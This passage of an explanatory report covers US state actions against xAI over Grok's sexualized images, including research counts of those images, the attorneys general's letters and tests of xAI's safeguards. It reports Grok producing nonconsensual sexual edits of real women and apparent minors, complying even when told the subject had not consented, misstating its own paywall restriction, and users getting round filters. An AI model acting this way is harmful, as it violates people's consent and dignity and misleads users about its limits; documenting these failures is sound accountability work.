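# How US states moved from a joint letter to lawsuits over Grok's sexual images, January to November 2026

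## What did Grok do, and how many sexual images did it make?

Grok is an AI chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in November 2023. It can also make and edit pictures. People use it through its own app and website, and through X, the social platform formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controls. In the last days of December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok's account on X posted the results publicly. Most of the people in these pictures were women, and some were children.

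On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI stop Grok from producing sexual images and remove the ones that remained. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. The city of Baltimore had filed its own complaint in March 2026, which describes the product in some detail. The claims in all three complaints are allegations until a court rules on them.

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them in the state's name. The 35 also included the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and three territories. Both states sued under their consumer protection laws, which prohibit deceptive practices toward consumers. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin 2026, Associated Press) reports that Virginia argues the companies misrepresented their safeguards. So the images matter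 in these cases mainly as evidence about what the companies told people.

Nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) are sexual or nude images of a real person, real or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, and many laws extend the term to computer-generated ones. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, lists a third category, "other non-consensual sexualized images". A lot of what Grok produced may belong in this third category. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini is not a nude, and whether it counts as "intimate" depends on which definition a court uses.

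### How the tool worked

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Grok through its mobile app, its website and the @grok account on X. Grok's image generator is called Aurora, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

On X, users could tag @Grok in a post and type a request for a picture, or press an "edit image" button on a photo they had uploaded or one already in somebody else's post. According to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), Grok could produce up to four images in roughly three to five seconds. The @Grok account then replied publicly in the thread. The Grok app and website worked in private. Baltimore alleges that they produced more explicit material than the X account did and could animate a still picture into a clip of 6 to 15 seconds with sound.

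In one case, a 23-year-old student, whom Bloomberg identified only as Maddie, posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another asked for the bikini to be replaced with dental floss. She found the results on New Year's Day, and she and her friends reported them to X but got no response. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) gives the full account.

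That pattern, in which a stranger tags Grok under another person's post, seems to have been the normal way to use the account. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all kinds of requests, including plain questions. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

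Accounts differ on when Grok's image tools opened to everyone. According to Virginia's complaint, as Rankin reported it, the companies rolled out image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. Baltimore says that Grok Imagine, the image and video feature that includes "spicy mode", launched on 4 August 2025 and became free to everyone about three days later, and that a new model, Grok 4.1, expanded the editing abilities around 17 November. The two accounts can both be true if the generator opened up in August and easy editing on X arrived in December. Researchers date the December step to the 29th, and South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* gives that date for the launch.

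Two days later, on 31 December, Musk shared Grok pictures of himself in a bikini and of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, dates the surge in interest to that moment. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many. Musk's posts came so soon after the launch that nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the new feature from that of his promotion.

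### From xAI to SpaceXSI

The company that made Grok has had three names in 2026 and has a new parent company, so the documents are confusing to compare. The early dates here come from the City of Baltimore.

Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, founded xAI in March 2023, and renamed Twitter X in July 2023. On 28 March 2025, xAI bought X in an all-stock deal worth about $33 billion, so one company owned both the tool that made the sexual images and the platform that spread them when they began appearing in large numbers. The acquisition of xAI by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was announced on 2 February 2026. In late March, a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026) described both X and xAI as part of SpaceX.

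In July, the xAI account on X announced that the company was now SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). On 4 October, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

The states sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence). Oregon's press release, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), uses "xAI" loosely for the AI and social media subsidiaries together. For the events of December and January, xAI is the company's correct name. SpaceX bought the business after the peak.

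### The counts

The numbers that the states quote come from outside researchers and journalists. They collected pictures that Grok's account had posted publicly on X, ran them through image-recognition models, and worked out what share looked sexual.

The largest figure, about 3 million sexualized images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies and campaigns against online hate. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. This dispute is a reason to examine CCDH's method, which The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) describes. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An OpenAI model scored each image for how likely it was to be sexualized,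 to be photorealistic, and to show a minor. People then reviewed the images flagged as likely showing a child and kept those in which the person clearly appeared to be under 18.

CCDH counted 12,995 sexualized images in its sample, or 65%, which scales up to an estimate of 3,002,712. It counted 101 sexualized images of children, or 0.5%, which scales up to 23,338. These figures come from CCDH's results table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

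The sampling error is tiny relative to the total, but not relative to the children's figure. At the usual 95% level, chance could move the 65% share by about 0.7 of a percentage point either way, so the total of 3 million could be off by some 30,000. The children's figure is based on 101 images in the sample, each representing about 231 on X. A different sample could easily have included anywhere from the low 80s to the low 120s, which puts the estimate between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

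Errors by the OpenAI model are a bigger worry than sampling error, at least for the headline total. If the model wrongly flagged just 5% of the images it called sexualized, and missed none, the total would drop by 150,000, five times the plausible sampling error. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed", but according to The Star's more detailed account, the manual review covered only images flagged as likely showing children. That means people checked the 101 images counted as showing children, while most of the 12,995 images counted as sexualized were identified by the model alone. The manual review could remove adults whom the model had mistaken for children, but it couldn't find children whom the model had mistaken for adults.

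The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), summarizing the lawsuits, incorrectly says Grok made the 3 million images in eight days. CCDH's window, 29 December to 8 January, is eleven days counting both ends, and Baltimore gives the same dates. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January as the end of the sample, but its rate of 190 sexualized images a minute matches the 3 million total only over eleven days. The error doesn't affect the totals, but using eight days would raise the rate to about 260 a minute, overstating it by more than a third.

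The attorneys general used the New York Times count in January. Conger and colleagues got the overall number, 4.4 million images in nine days, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. To estimate how many were sexual, they analyzed 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January with two AI models, one that picked out images containing women and one that judged whether an image was sexual. Reporters then checked a selection of the results by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts "most likely" contained sexualized imagery of women, which would be about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images. *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026), a press release from the North Carolina Department of Justice, gives the figure without the words "most likely".

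This estimate also relies on extrapolation, because the Times took the 41% figure from seven days and applied it to nine. If users were asking for something different on 31 December or 8 January, the total would change, but probably not by much.

The earliest widely quoted figure, which is also the least documented, comes from Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher. Oh analyzed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The five other leading websites for such content averaged 79 new AI undressing images an hour. Bloomberg reported these figures on 7 January, in a story that The Star reprinted, but did not describe how Oh sorted the images.

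### Why the figures differ

| Who counted | Dates | What counted | Share of Grok's images | Average per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of men, women and children | 65% | about 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% | about 8,300 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | about 6,700 |
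| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | no estimate |

The different time periods explain very little of the gap between CCDH's and the Times's counts of sexualized images. CCDH's period starts two days earlier, on 29 December, and both extra days fall within a stretch in which the Times counted 311,762 images of all kinds. Those days can therefore add at most about 0.3 million images to the Times's total of 4.4 million, which is consistent with CCDH's total of 4.6 million. The two groups agree on how many images Grok posted but disagree on how many of them were sexualized.

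Much of the gap between CCDH's 65% and the Times's 41% comes from different definitions. The Times counted only images of women, while CCDH counted images of anyone. Engadget reports that CCDH's definition of "sexualized" included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and sexual fluids. Bouchaud found that 81% of the minimally dressed people in Grok's pictures appeared to be women. Applying that share to CCDH's 65% gives about 53%, which closes half the gap. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* attributes to CCDH a figure of almost two million images showing women, which would close nearly all of it. The rest could come from a stricter definition at the Times, which described its own estimate as conservative.

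Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour is good evidence that Grok produced far more than the specialist "undressing" sites, but it adds almost nothing to the other two counts as an estimate of the total. At that rate, nine days would produce about 1.4 million images, which is fairly close to 1.8 million. However, Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, which would mean Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in all, while the Times's total works out to more than 20,000. A quiet day is an unlikely explanation, since X's head of product was boasting on 6 January about record traffic. Either Oh's collection caught only part of what Grok posted or the 85% describes some other set of images. Usage was also changing too fast for one day's count, multiplied by nine, to give a reliable total.

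Bouchaud's numbers are more useful as a check, because the method is public and the sample is the same size as CCDH's. Bouchaud used a Google model to classify 20,000 Grok images, and a manual review of 100 of them supported the proportions. Just over half of the 20,000 showed people in minimal attire. Six of the eight days sampled came before Musk's bikini post, which hints that the mix of requests was already heavily sexual and that the main change in January was a sharp rise in volume. The evidence is limited because Bouchaud doesn't break the sample down by day.

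The two samples differ more on images of children. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, in any kind of dress. A manual search of those found 30 pictures of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in a sample of the same size. Scaling Bouchaud's 30 images up to 4.6 million gives about 7,000, compared with CCDH's estimate of 23,000. Neither figure refutes the other, because the samples cover different dates and use different criteria (a child can be fully dressed in a sexual pose). Still, the 23,000 should carry wider error bars than the 3 million, for reasons that go well beyond sample size. It is also not a count of CSAM in the legal sense, since a picture that a researcher classes as sexualized may not meet a statute's definition. CCDH reported all the images of children it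 found to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that handles reports of such material.

### Consent and the number of people

The lawsuits are about real people who did not consent, but the large counts don't show how many of the images depict such people. Engadget points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its count of 3 million includes both altered photographs of real women and pictures of people who don't exist, which Grok made from a text description alone. It also includes images of people who were happy with the result. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, would meet CCDH's definition of a sexualized image.

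Copyleaks, which makes tools for detecting AI content, estimated that roughly one nonconsensual image a minute appeared in the stream of Grok images it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's average for all sexualized images is 190 a minute, but comparing the two figures doesn't give a reliable nonconsensual share. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, watched only one day at the very start of the surge, and may not have seen the whole stream. The evidence on how people used the account suggests a share much higher than one in 190. Strangers did most of the tagging, and Bouchaud could match only 6% of images to a public figure, concluding that the great majority probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. The total number of nonconsensual images could be anywhere from many thousands to a couple of million,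 and the upper part of that range seems more likely.

The counts also don't show how many people were depicted. According to The Record, the two attorneys general said that Grok's output victimized millions of people. If they meant millions of people depicted, none of the counts can support the claim. Users could alter a single photograph dozens of times, and no one has published a count of distinct faces. Such a count is possible, as academic researchers showed with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos. They counted 43,000 videos showing 3,800 individuals at the forum's peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

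All of these counts also cover only what Grok's account posted publicly on X. They leave out the app and the website, where the output was private and more explicit, and that omission could be large. In late January Musk said that Grok's text-to-image feature had made 5.5 billion images in 30 days, a promotional figure, reported by The Star, that is more than a thousand times CCDH's total. It is not known how many of those images were sexual or showed a real person. The studied period also ends on 8 January, just as X limited image-making by the account to paying users. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13 and 14 January the share of minimally dressed people in the account's pictures had fallen below 10%, so the early rates can't be extrapolated to later weeks.

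The company can best fill these gaps. Early in 2026, Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked Musk to state by 5 March how many images the "edit image" feature had created and how many X had removed for breaking its rules. Virginia and Oregon can now seek the same information through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can require the other to hand over evidence.

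## What did the states demand of xAI in January 2026?

On 14 January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI and X. Miller (2026), in *Calif. to probe X's Grok chatbot*, described it as the first by any US state. Two days later Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop allegedly unlawful conduct. In it, he accused the company of breaking particular laws and set a deadline. On 23 January, 35 other attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter, mostly asking what it planned to do next.

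### California's investigation

Bonta was under some pressure to act. Governor Gavin Newsom had called for an investigation, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had reminded Bonta's office that it could use AB 621, a new state law she wrote on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). On 13 January the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims of such deepfakes sue, CyberScoop reported. The same day, eight senators wrote to X and other AI companies to ask about "bikini" and "non-nude" pictures, according to National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026).

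Bonta's announcement did not specify which laws xAI might have broken. The obvious candidate was AB 621, which had taken effect two weeks earlier. The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk's AI company after 'avalanche' of complaints* (2026) explains that it strengthened a 2019 law. Public prosecutors can now bring cases against companies that "recklessly aid and abet" the distribution of sexual deepfakes, which matters for Grok because X users typed the requests and xAI supplied the tool. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person pictured suffered actual harm. The most a judge can award a victim rose from $150,000 to $250,000, and websites that refuse to comply within 30 days face penalties of $25,000 per violation.

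Sam Dordulian, a lawyer who used to work in the sex crimes unit of the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office, told The Markup that X and xAI appeared to be violating AB 621. Dordulian now represents people in deepfake cases, so the opinion is not neutral. Dordulian also noted that existing laws apply only when someone distributes the image, so they may not cover a person who makes a fake nude and keeps it. This gap matters little for a case about Grok's public posts on X, but it could matter more for a case about the private Grok app and website.

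California Attorney General Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on Friday 16 January. According to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he demanded that xAI stop creating or publishing sexually explicit digital images of minors or of people who had not consented, and stop helping others to do so. A separate demand covered any image, including an AI-generated one, of someone who is or appears to be under 18 engaging in sexual conduct or simulating it. Bonta gave xAI five days to confirm what steps it was taking.

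This time Bonta cited statutes:

- Section 1708.86 of the Civil Code, the sexual deepfake law that AB 621 amended.
- Sections 311 and following of the Penal Code, which deal with CSAM.
- Section 647(j)(4) of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to distribute someone's intimate images without consent.
- Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

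Section 17200 is the closest of these to the consumer protection laws that Virginia and Oregon used in November. It also lets the state act against a business for conduct that another law forbids, so Bonta could use it alongside the other laws on the list.

Bonta's demands about images of adults covered only "sexually explicit" material, and The Markup describes AB 621 as protecting people depicted nude or committing sexual acts. A fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini is probably not covered. Such pictures made up a large part of what the researchers counted, so xAI could have complied with Bonta's letter and still left many of the January images online. The release also cites an analysis, evidently Bouchaud's, but describes its sample of 20,000 images as if it were everything Grok made over the holidays.

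### Who signed the joint letter

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, also opened an investigation and asked residents harmed by Grok's images to come forward, according to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation*. Most other states began by talking to the company, and several attorneys general met with xAI in the days before 23 January. Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday took part and then co-wrote the joint letter, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI Demanding Change* (2026).

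State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes* names the other leaders as William Tong of Connecticut, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah. Tong and Jackson are Democrats, and Sunday and Brown are Republicans. Jackson and Brown had already formed a bipartisan task force on AI in 2025, and it first met the week before the letter, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice.

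The signatories came from 31 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. Virginia and Oregon signed, as did conservative states such as Idaho, Oklahoma and Wyoming and liberal ones such as New York, Illinois and Washington. The three most populous states, California, Texas and Florida, did not sign.

Press releases and news stories differ on how many attorneys general joined. The Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026) gives 33. Its list omits Delaware and South Dakota, which other offices include, such as the Wisconsin Department of Justice in *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026). Perhaps Maryland wrote its release before those two joined. The Oklahoma Attorney General's Office's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026) counts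 Oklahoma's attorney general and 34 others, which makes 35 again.

WIRED counted at least 37 attorneys general taking some kind of action against xAI, whether or not they signed the letter. Social Media Today, drawing on WIRED's article, described a group of more than 37. Bonta is one of the two in WIRED's count beyond those who signed. Arizona signed, so Mayes can't be the other, and at least one more attorney general must have acted separately.

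PhillyVoice's *Pa., N.J. attorneys general join push to halt nonconsensual sexual deepfakes* (2026) also gets the date slightly wrong. It dates the signing of the letter to Monday 26 January, which is when Attorney General Sunday's office announced it. He had sent it the previous Friday.

### The four requests

The attorneys general asked xAI to explain how it would do four things, rather than simply telling it to do them. *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, an analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye, calls these requests for information, made as part of a continuing dialogue.

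**Stop Grok from making the images.** The attorneys general wanted xAI to make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. This is a much harder standard than reducing the number of such images. A filter that blocked 99% of requests would still fail it, and at Grok's volume in early January, the remaining 1% could have produced thousands of images. Kelley Drye adds that the attorneys general wanted xAI to do more than put the feature behind a paywall. X's early January paywall reduced the number of people who could make fake nudes but did not change Grok's ability to produce them.

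**Remove existing images.** The attorneys general asked xAI to eliminate the sexual images already made with Grok. They wrote that because xAI had built the tools and let them "run rampant for a time", it "must do more than disable their use." This demand went further than the Take It Down Act, a federal law that from May 2026 would require platforms to remove such images when the people in them ask. xAI would have to search for the images itself rather than wait for victims to find and report them. The attorneys general also urged xAI to start honoring removal requests before May and, according to Kelley Drye, cited cases in which X had failed to take images down. X had also left reports from Maddie, the student, unanswered.

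**Act against the users responsible.** State offices describe this request slightly differently. The North Carolina Department of Justice refers to users who generated "this content", meaning nonconsensual sexual images. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office, refers to users who generated "illegal content" and says xAI should report them to the authorities. The D.C. wording is narrower, because a person who asked for a bikini picture may have broken no law. New York's account, in Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*, says xAI should suspend the users. This was the only request that did not require changes to the product, and the easiest for xAI to accept, since Musk had already promised "consequences" for people who used Grok to make illegal content.

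**Let people on X opt out.** The attorneys general asked xAI to give X users control over whether Grok could edit their content. At a minimum, they wanted users to be able "to easily prohibit the @Grok account from responding to their posts" or editing their images at someone else's request. This addressed the usual form of abuse, in which strangers tagged Grok under other people's posts. Anyone with an X account can check whether the setting exists. However, it would not protect people who don't use X, or stop a stranger from saving a photograph and uploading it to Grok's website.

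### Why xAI's first changes did not satisfy them

The attorneys general thanked xAI for the recent meeting and acknowledged that the company had taken measures to prevent NCII. Most of the state releases add that these measures "appear to have reduced" the number of images.

The Wisconsin Department of Justice says that xAI "has indicated" that it took the measures, and it attributes the account of what Grok did to media reports. The other offices mostly state these things as fact. Wisconsin's wording is probably a fairer description of what the states knew in January, when they were relying on journalists, outside researchers and xAI's statements to them. None of them had yet used a lawsuit to get the company's own records.

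The attorneys general's main doubt was whether xAI's changes worked. In mid-January xAI had announced technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The attorneys general introduced these measures with "You claim", and wrote that they were concerned that the efforts "may not have completely solved the issues". They wanted assurances that the safeguards were effective and durable and that xAI enforced them consistently. They also objected to NCII beyond X, "wherever it is made or found", as quoted by National Law Review, so a fix that applied only to the @Grok account could not meet their objection.

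The attorneys general also wrote that the ability to create NCII appeared to be "a feature, not a bug", according to passages quoted in CNHI's *Pa.'s Sunday joins AGs' call on Musk's xAI to disable chatbot*. They said xAI had purposefully developed its models to produce explicit text and images and had repeatedly used this as a selling point, and they gave spicy mode as an example.

The law firm Kelley Drye says the attorneys general did not accuse xAI of purposefully designing the platform for malicious purposes. That reading is defensible, because they used words like "seemed" and "appeared", and a company can set out to make a chatbot that produces pornography without wanting it to undress real people. But they also wrote that Grok seemed to be encouraging the abuse "by design", which is very close to the accusation the firm says they did not make.

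According to Social Media Today, Musk complained that other apps could make the same pictures and that regulators were not pursuing them as vigorously. The attorneys general agreed that other companies were also responsible. They argued that Grok "merits special attention" because xAI had promoted and facilitated making the images and releasing them publicly, and had made the process as easy as a click. They called xAI a market leader and the only major AI lab to connect such tools directly to a social media platform with hundreds of millions of users. For these reasons, they wrote, the steps xAI took would "establish industry benchmarks". They added that a company investing tens of billions of dollars in AI was obliged to spend enough on preventing this kind of harm.

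The point about X seems stronger than the point about market share, because plenty of AI companies are large but none of the others could post an altered photograph under the original, where the victim's friends would see it. Oh's comparison with the specialist undressing sites also supports singling out Grok. The states were also looking at other companies. In 2025 Jackson pressed Apple, Microsoft and Meta for safeguards on chatbots that talk to children, and asked search engines and payment companies to help stop people from profiting from sexual deepfakes. Kelley Drye expected attorneys general to want the same protections from other AI platforms.

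### What the letters could force xAI to do

Neither letter could force xAI to do anything. No state filed a lawsuit in January, though some outlets called the joint letter one. The Mendocino Voice headline *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) is also too strong, because an attorney general can demand that a company stop but needs a court order to force it to.

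California's letter still carried more weight, because Bonta had an open investigation, in which an attorney general can normally subpoena documents and testimony. By telling xAI which laws it appeared to be breaking, Bonta also made it harder for the company to claim later that it had not known. That could matter a lot under AB 621, which requires the state to show that a company was at least reckless. Bonta acknowledged xAI's recent changes but said their impact was unclear.

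The joint letter had less legal force. The attorneys general wrote that Grok's output "may" violate state and federal laws, and xAI faced no penalty for failing to answer. Kelley Drye points out that most of the signatories had not announced a formal investigation, and describes them as using the "power of the pen and press". The firm says attorneys general write such letters even when they may have no clear path to an enforcement action. But each of the 35 could still investigate or sue separately, so xAI risked action in 35 jurisdictions if it ignored the letter.

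The January letter gave little indication that Virginia and Oregon would eventually turn to consumer protection law. The Pennsylvania and D.C. offices' descriptions of the laws that Grok's output might violate mention those on nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, along with legal remedies for victims, but not consumer protection. The closest the attorneys general came to raising it was when they complained about how xAI had marketed Grok.

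xAI said little in public. When reporters asked about California's investigation, the company sent an email that did not address their questions, according to The Markup. Musk posted the same day that he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had generated: "Literally zero." This is a narrower denial than it sounds. The children in the images that CCDH counted were not necessarily naked, so its findings don't directly contradict Musk. Two days later, however, Bonta's office cited reports that xAI had produced photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity. If those reports are right, Musk was either wrong or badly informed.

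According to CNHI, xAI also stressed that it already removed and reported CSAM and enforced X's existing rules against nonconsensual sexual images. xAI does not appear to have published an answer to the four requests in January.

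## What did xAI change, and did the images stop?

Grok's public account on X posted far fewer sexual images from mid-January 2026, but people could still make them with other versions of Grok. Virginia and Oregon claim that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, so it matters what the companies promised and which version each promise covered. A promise could have been false from the start, true of one version but understood to cover them all, or about a real safeguard that sometimes failed.

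People could use Grok in four places: the public @Grok account on X, a private chatbot inside X (which the companies call "Grok in X"), the Grok.com website and the standalone app. The table lists the changes the companies announced in January or described later. "No" means only that the companies did not mention that place when they described the change, so the change may still have applied there.

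| Date | Change | @Grok account | Chatbot inside X | Website | App |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 January | Stronger filters against sexualized images of children | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 or 9 January | Image-making for paying subscribers only | Yes | No | No | No |
| 14 January | Block on editing real people into revealing clothes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 14 January | Block on generating such images in places where they are illegal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
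| 20 January | Worldwide limits on images of real people in revealing clothes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### The limit to paying subscribers

The New York Times (2026) reported that X restricted the Grok account's image-making to paying subscribers on 8 January, and that the number of images then fell significantly. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), from a case against xAI and two X companies, dates the change to about 9 January. The companies told the court that the limit stopped people from making images anonymously.

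*The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the paywall did not stop subscribers from using Grok to undress women in photographs. Rankin reports Virginia's argument that the change "simply made that generation profitable". That can be true even though the number of images fell, because a paywall excludes most people but still brings in money from those who subscribe.

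Grok also told users that only paying subscribers could now use its image features, which overstated the restriction. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test in which a reporter for The Verge asked Grok to remove clothing from photographs of himself. It did so for free on the app, on the website and in the chatbot inside X. A test on one man's photographs can't establish a failure rate or show how Grok would have treated a picture of a woman, but it does show that the paywall did not cover every version.

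### The block of 14 January

On 14 January, X's safety team announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The restriction applied to everyone, including paying subscribers, according to TechSpot (2026).

In the same post, X said it would also stop all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes, both through the account and in the chatbot inside X. This would apply only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by DW, and X did not say which ones those were. A fake bikini picture of an adult is probably legal in much of the United States, so this second measure may have done little for people in Virginia or Oregon.

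X's announcement did not mention the Grok app or website. According to the Dutch judgment, the "edit image" button on X took users to the app or website, where a "Share on X" button let them post the result back on X. Users could therefore edit a photograph from X in a version of Grok that the announcement did not cover, then post the altered image on X.

### Did Grok's account on X improve?

On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) cited several early reports that the block was not yet working. TechSpot also cited reports that people could easily get round it.

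The later evidence is much more favorable to the companies. AI Forensics found that the share of revealing pictures had already dropped sharply by 13 and 14 January, although X announced the block only on the 14th. A paywall alone would reduce the number of pictures but not necessarily the share that were sexual, so xAI may have started filtering requests before announcing it.

Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the second half of January found that its public account no longer produced sexualized images in the same large numbers. The attorneys general acknowledged in their joint letter that there seemed to be fewer, although the Washington State Attorney General's Office called xAI's measures "limited".

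The announcement of 14 January seems to have been roughly true of the account it named, at least after the first day or so, but news reports differed on its scope. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) first says that xAI was stopping people from using the chatbot for such pictures, and only later that the changes applied to users on X. CNN's Delouya and Gold, in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, made clear from the start that the change was limited to X. If reporters with the text in front of them described it so differently, ordinary users could easily have misread it too. Rankin reports that Virginia calls X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading" and alleges that people could still make the images on the app and website.

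### Tests of the other versions in January

The Guardian tested Grok within two days of the announcement. In a 16 January article quoted in the Dutch judgment, the newspaper reported turning photographs of fully clothed, real women into short videos of them stripping down to bikinis. The quoted passage gives no number of attempts. X's announcement had referred to editing images and did not mention video, so the videos may not contradict it. The Guardian could also post the videos on X with no sign of moderation, and anyone with an account could see them within seconds, so X evidently wasn't catching them when they were uploaded.

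AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). The analysis doesn't show whether Grok accepted most requests for such images, because that would require a count of the requests it refused. It also doesn't show how many of the people depicted were real. The researchers established that the restrictions on X did not cover Grok's website or Grok Imagine. Working with WIRED, they found that the website and the app could produce full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit material than Grok's account on X could.

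The Reuters test is the most informative, because the reporters counted their attempts and repeated the exercise two weeks later. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, using made-up stories in which the person had not agreed. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries the full results:

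| Dates | Attempts | Sexualized images produced | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 requests that Grok fulfilled, Reuters reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that they would use the picture to degrade the person. So a lack of information about consent was not the problem. Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. That makes it hard to argue that no company could have blocked such requests in January 2026.

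Grok failed to produce the requested picture 24 times across the two rounds, but called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error or made a picture of somebody else, so some apparent refusals may have been malfunctions.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any, so the test does not show how Grok would have handled the most serious requests. Many of the pictures may also have been legal in the United States, so they may not have broken promises that covered only illegal material.

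### The worldwide limits of 20 January

In a letter of 6 March to Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, the companies' lawyers wrote that "stringent technical safeguards" against pictures of real people in revealing attire had been in place worldwide since at least 20 January. They said the safeguards covered the account, the chatbot inside X and the website. If that is right, within a week of its 14 January announcement xAI had closed two of the gaps the announcement left.

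Reuters ran its second round a week after that change. The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, which could be a modest improvement, but with samples this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, including what they had changed between the two rounds, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

The Irish Examiner article refers only to "the Grok chatbot" as distinct from the public account, so it is unclear which version the reporters used. If they used the app, the companies' description of 20 January did not cover that version. If they used the website or the chatbot inside X, a success rate of two in three means the "stringent" safeguards were working badly.

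### The Dutch test in March

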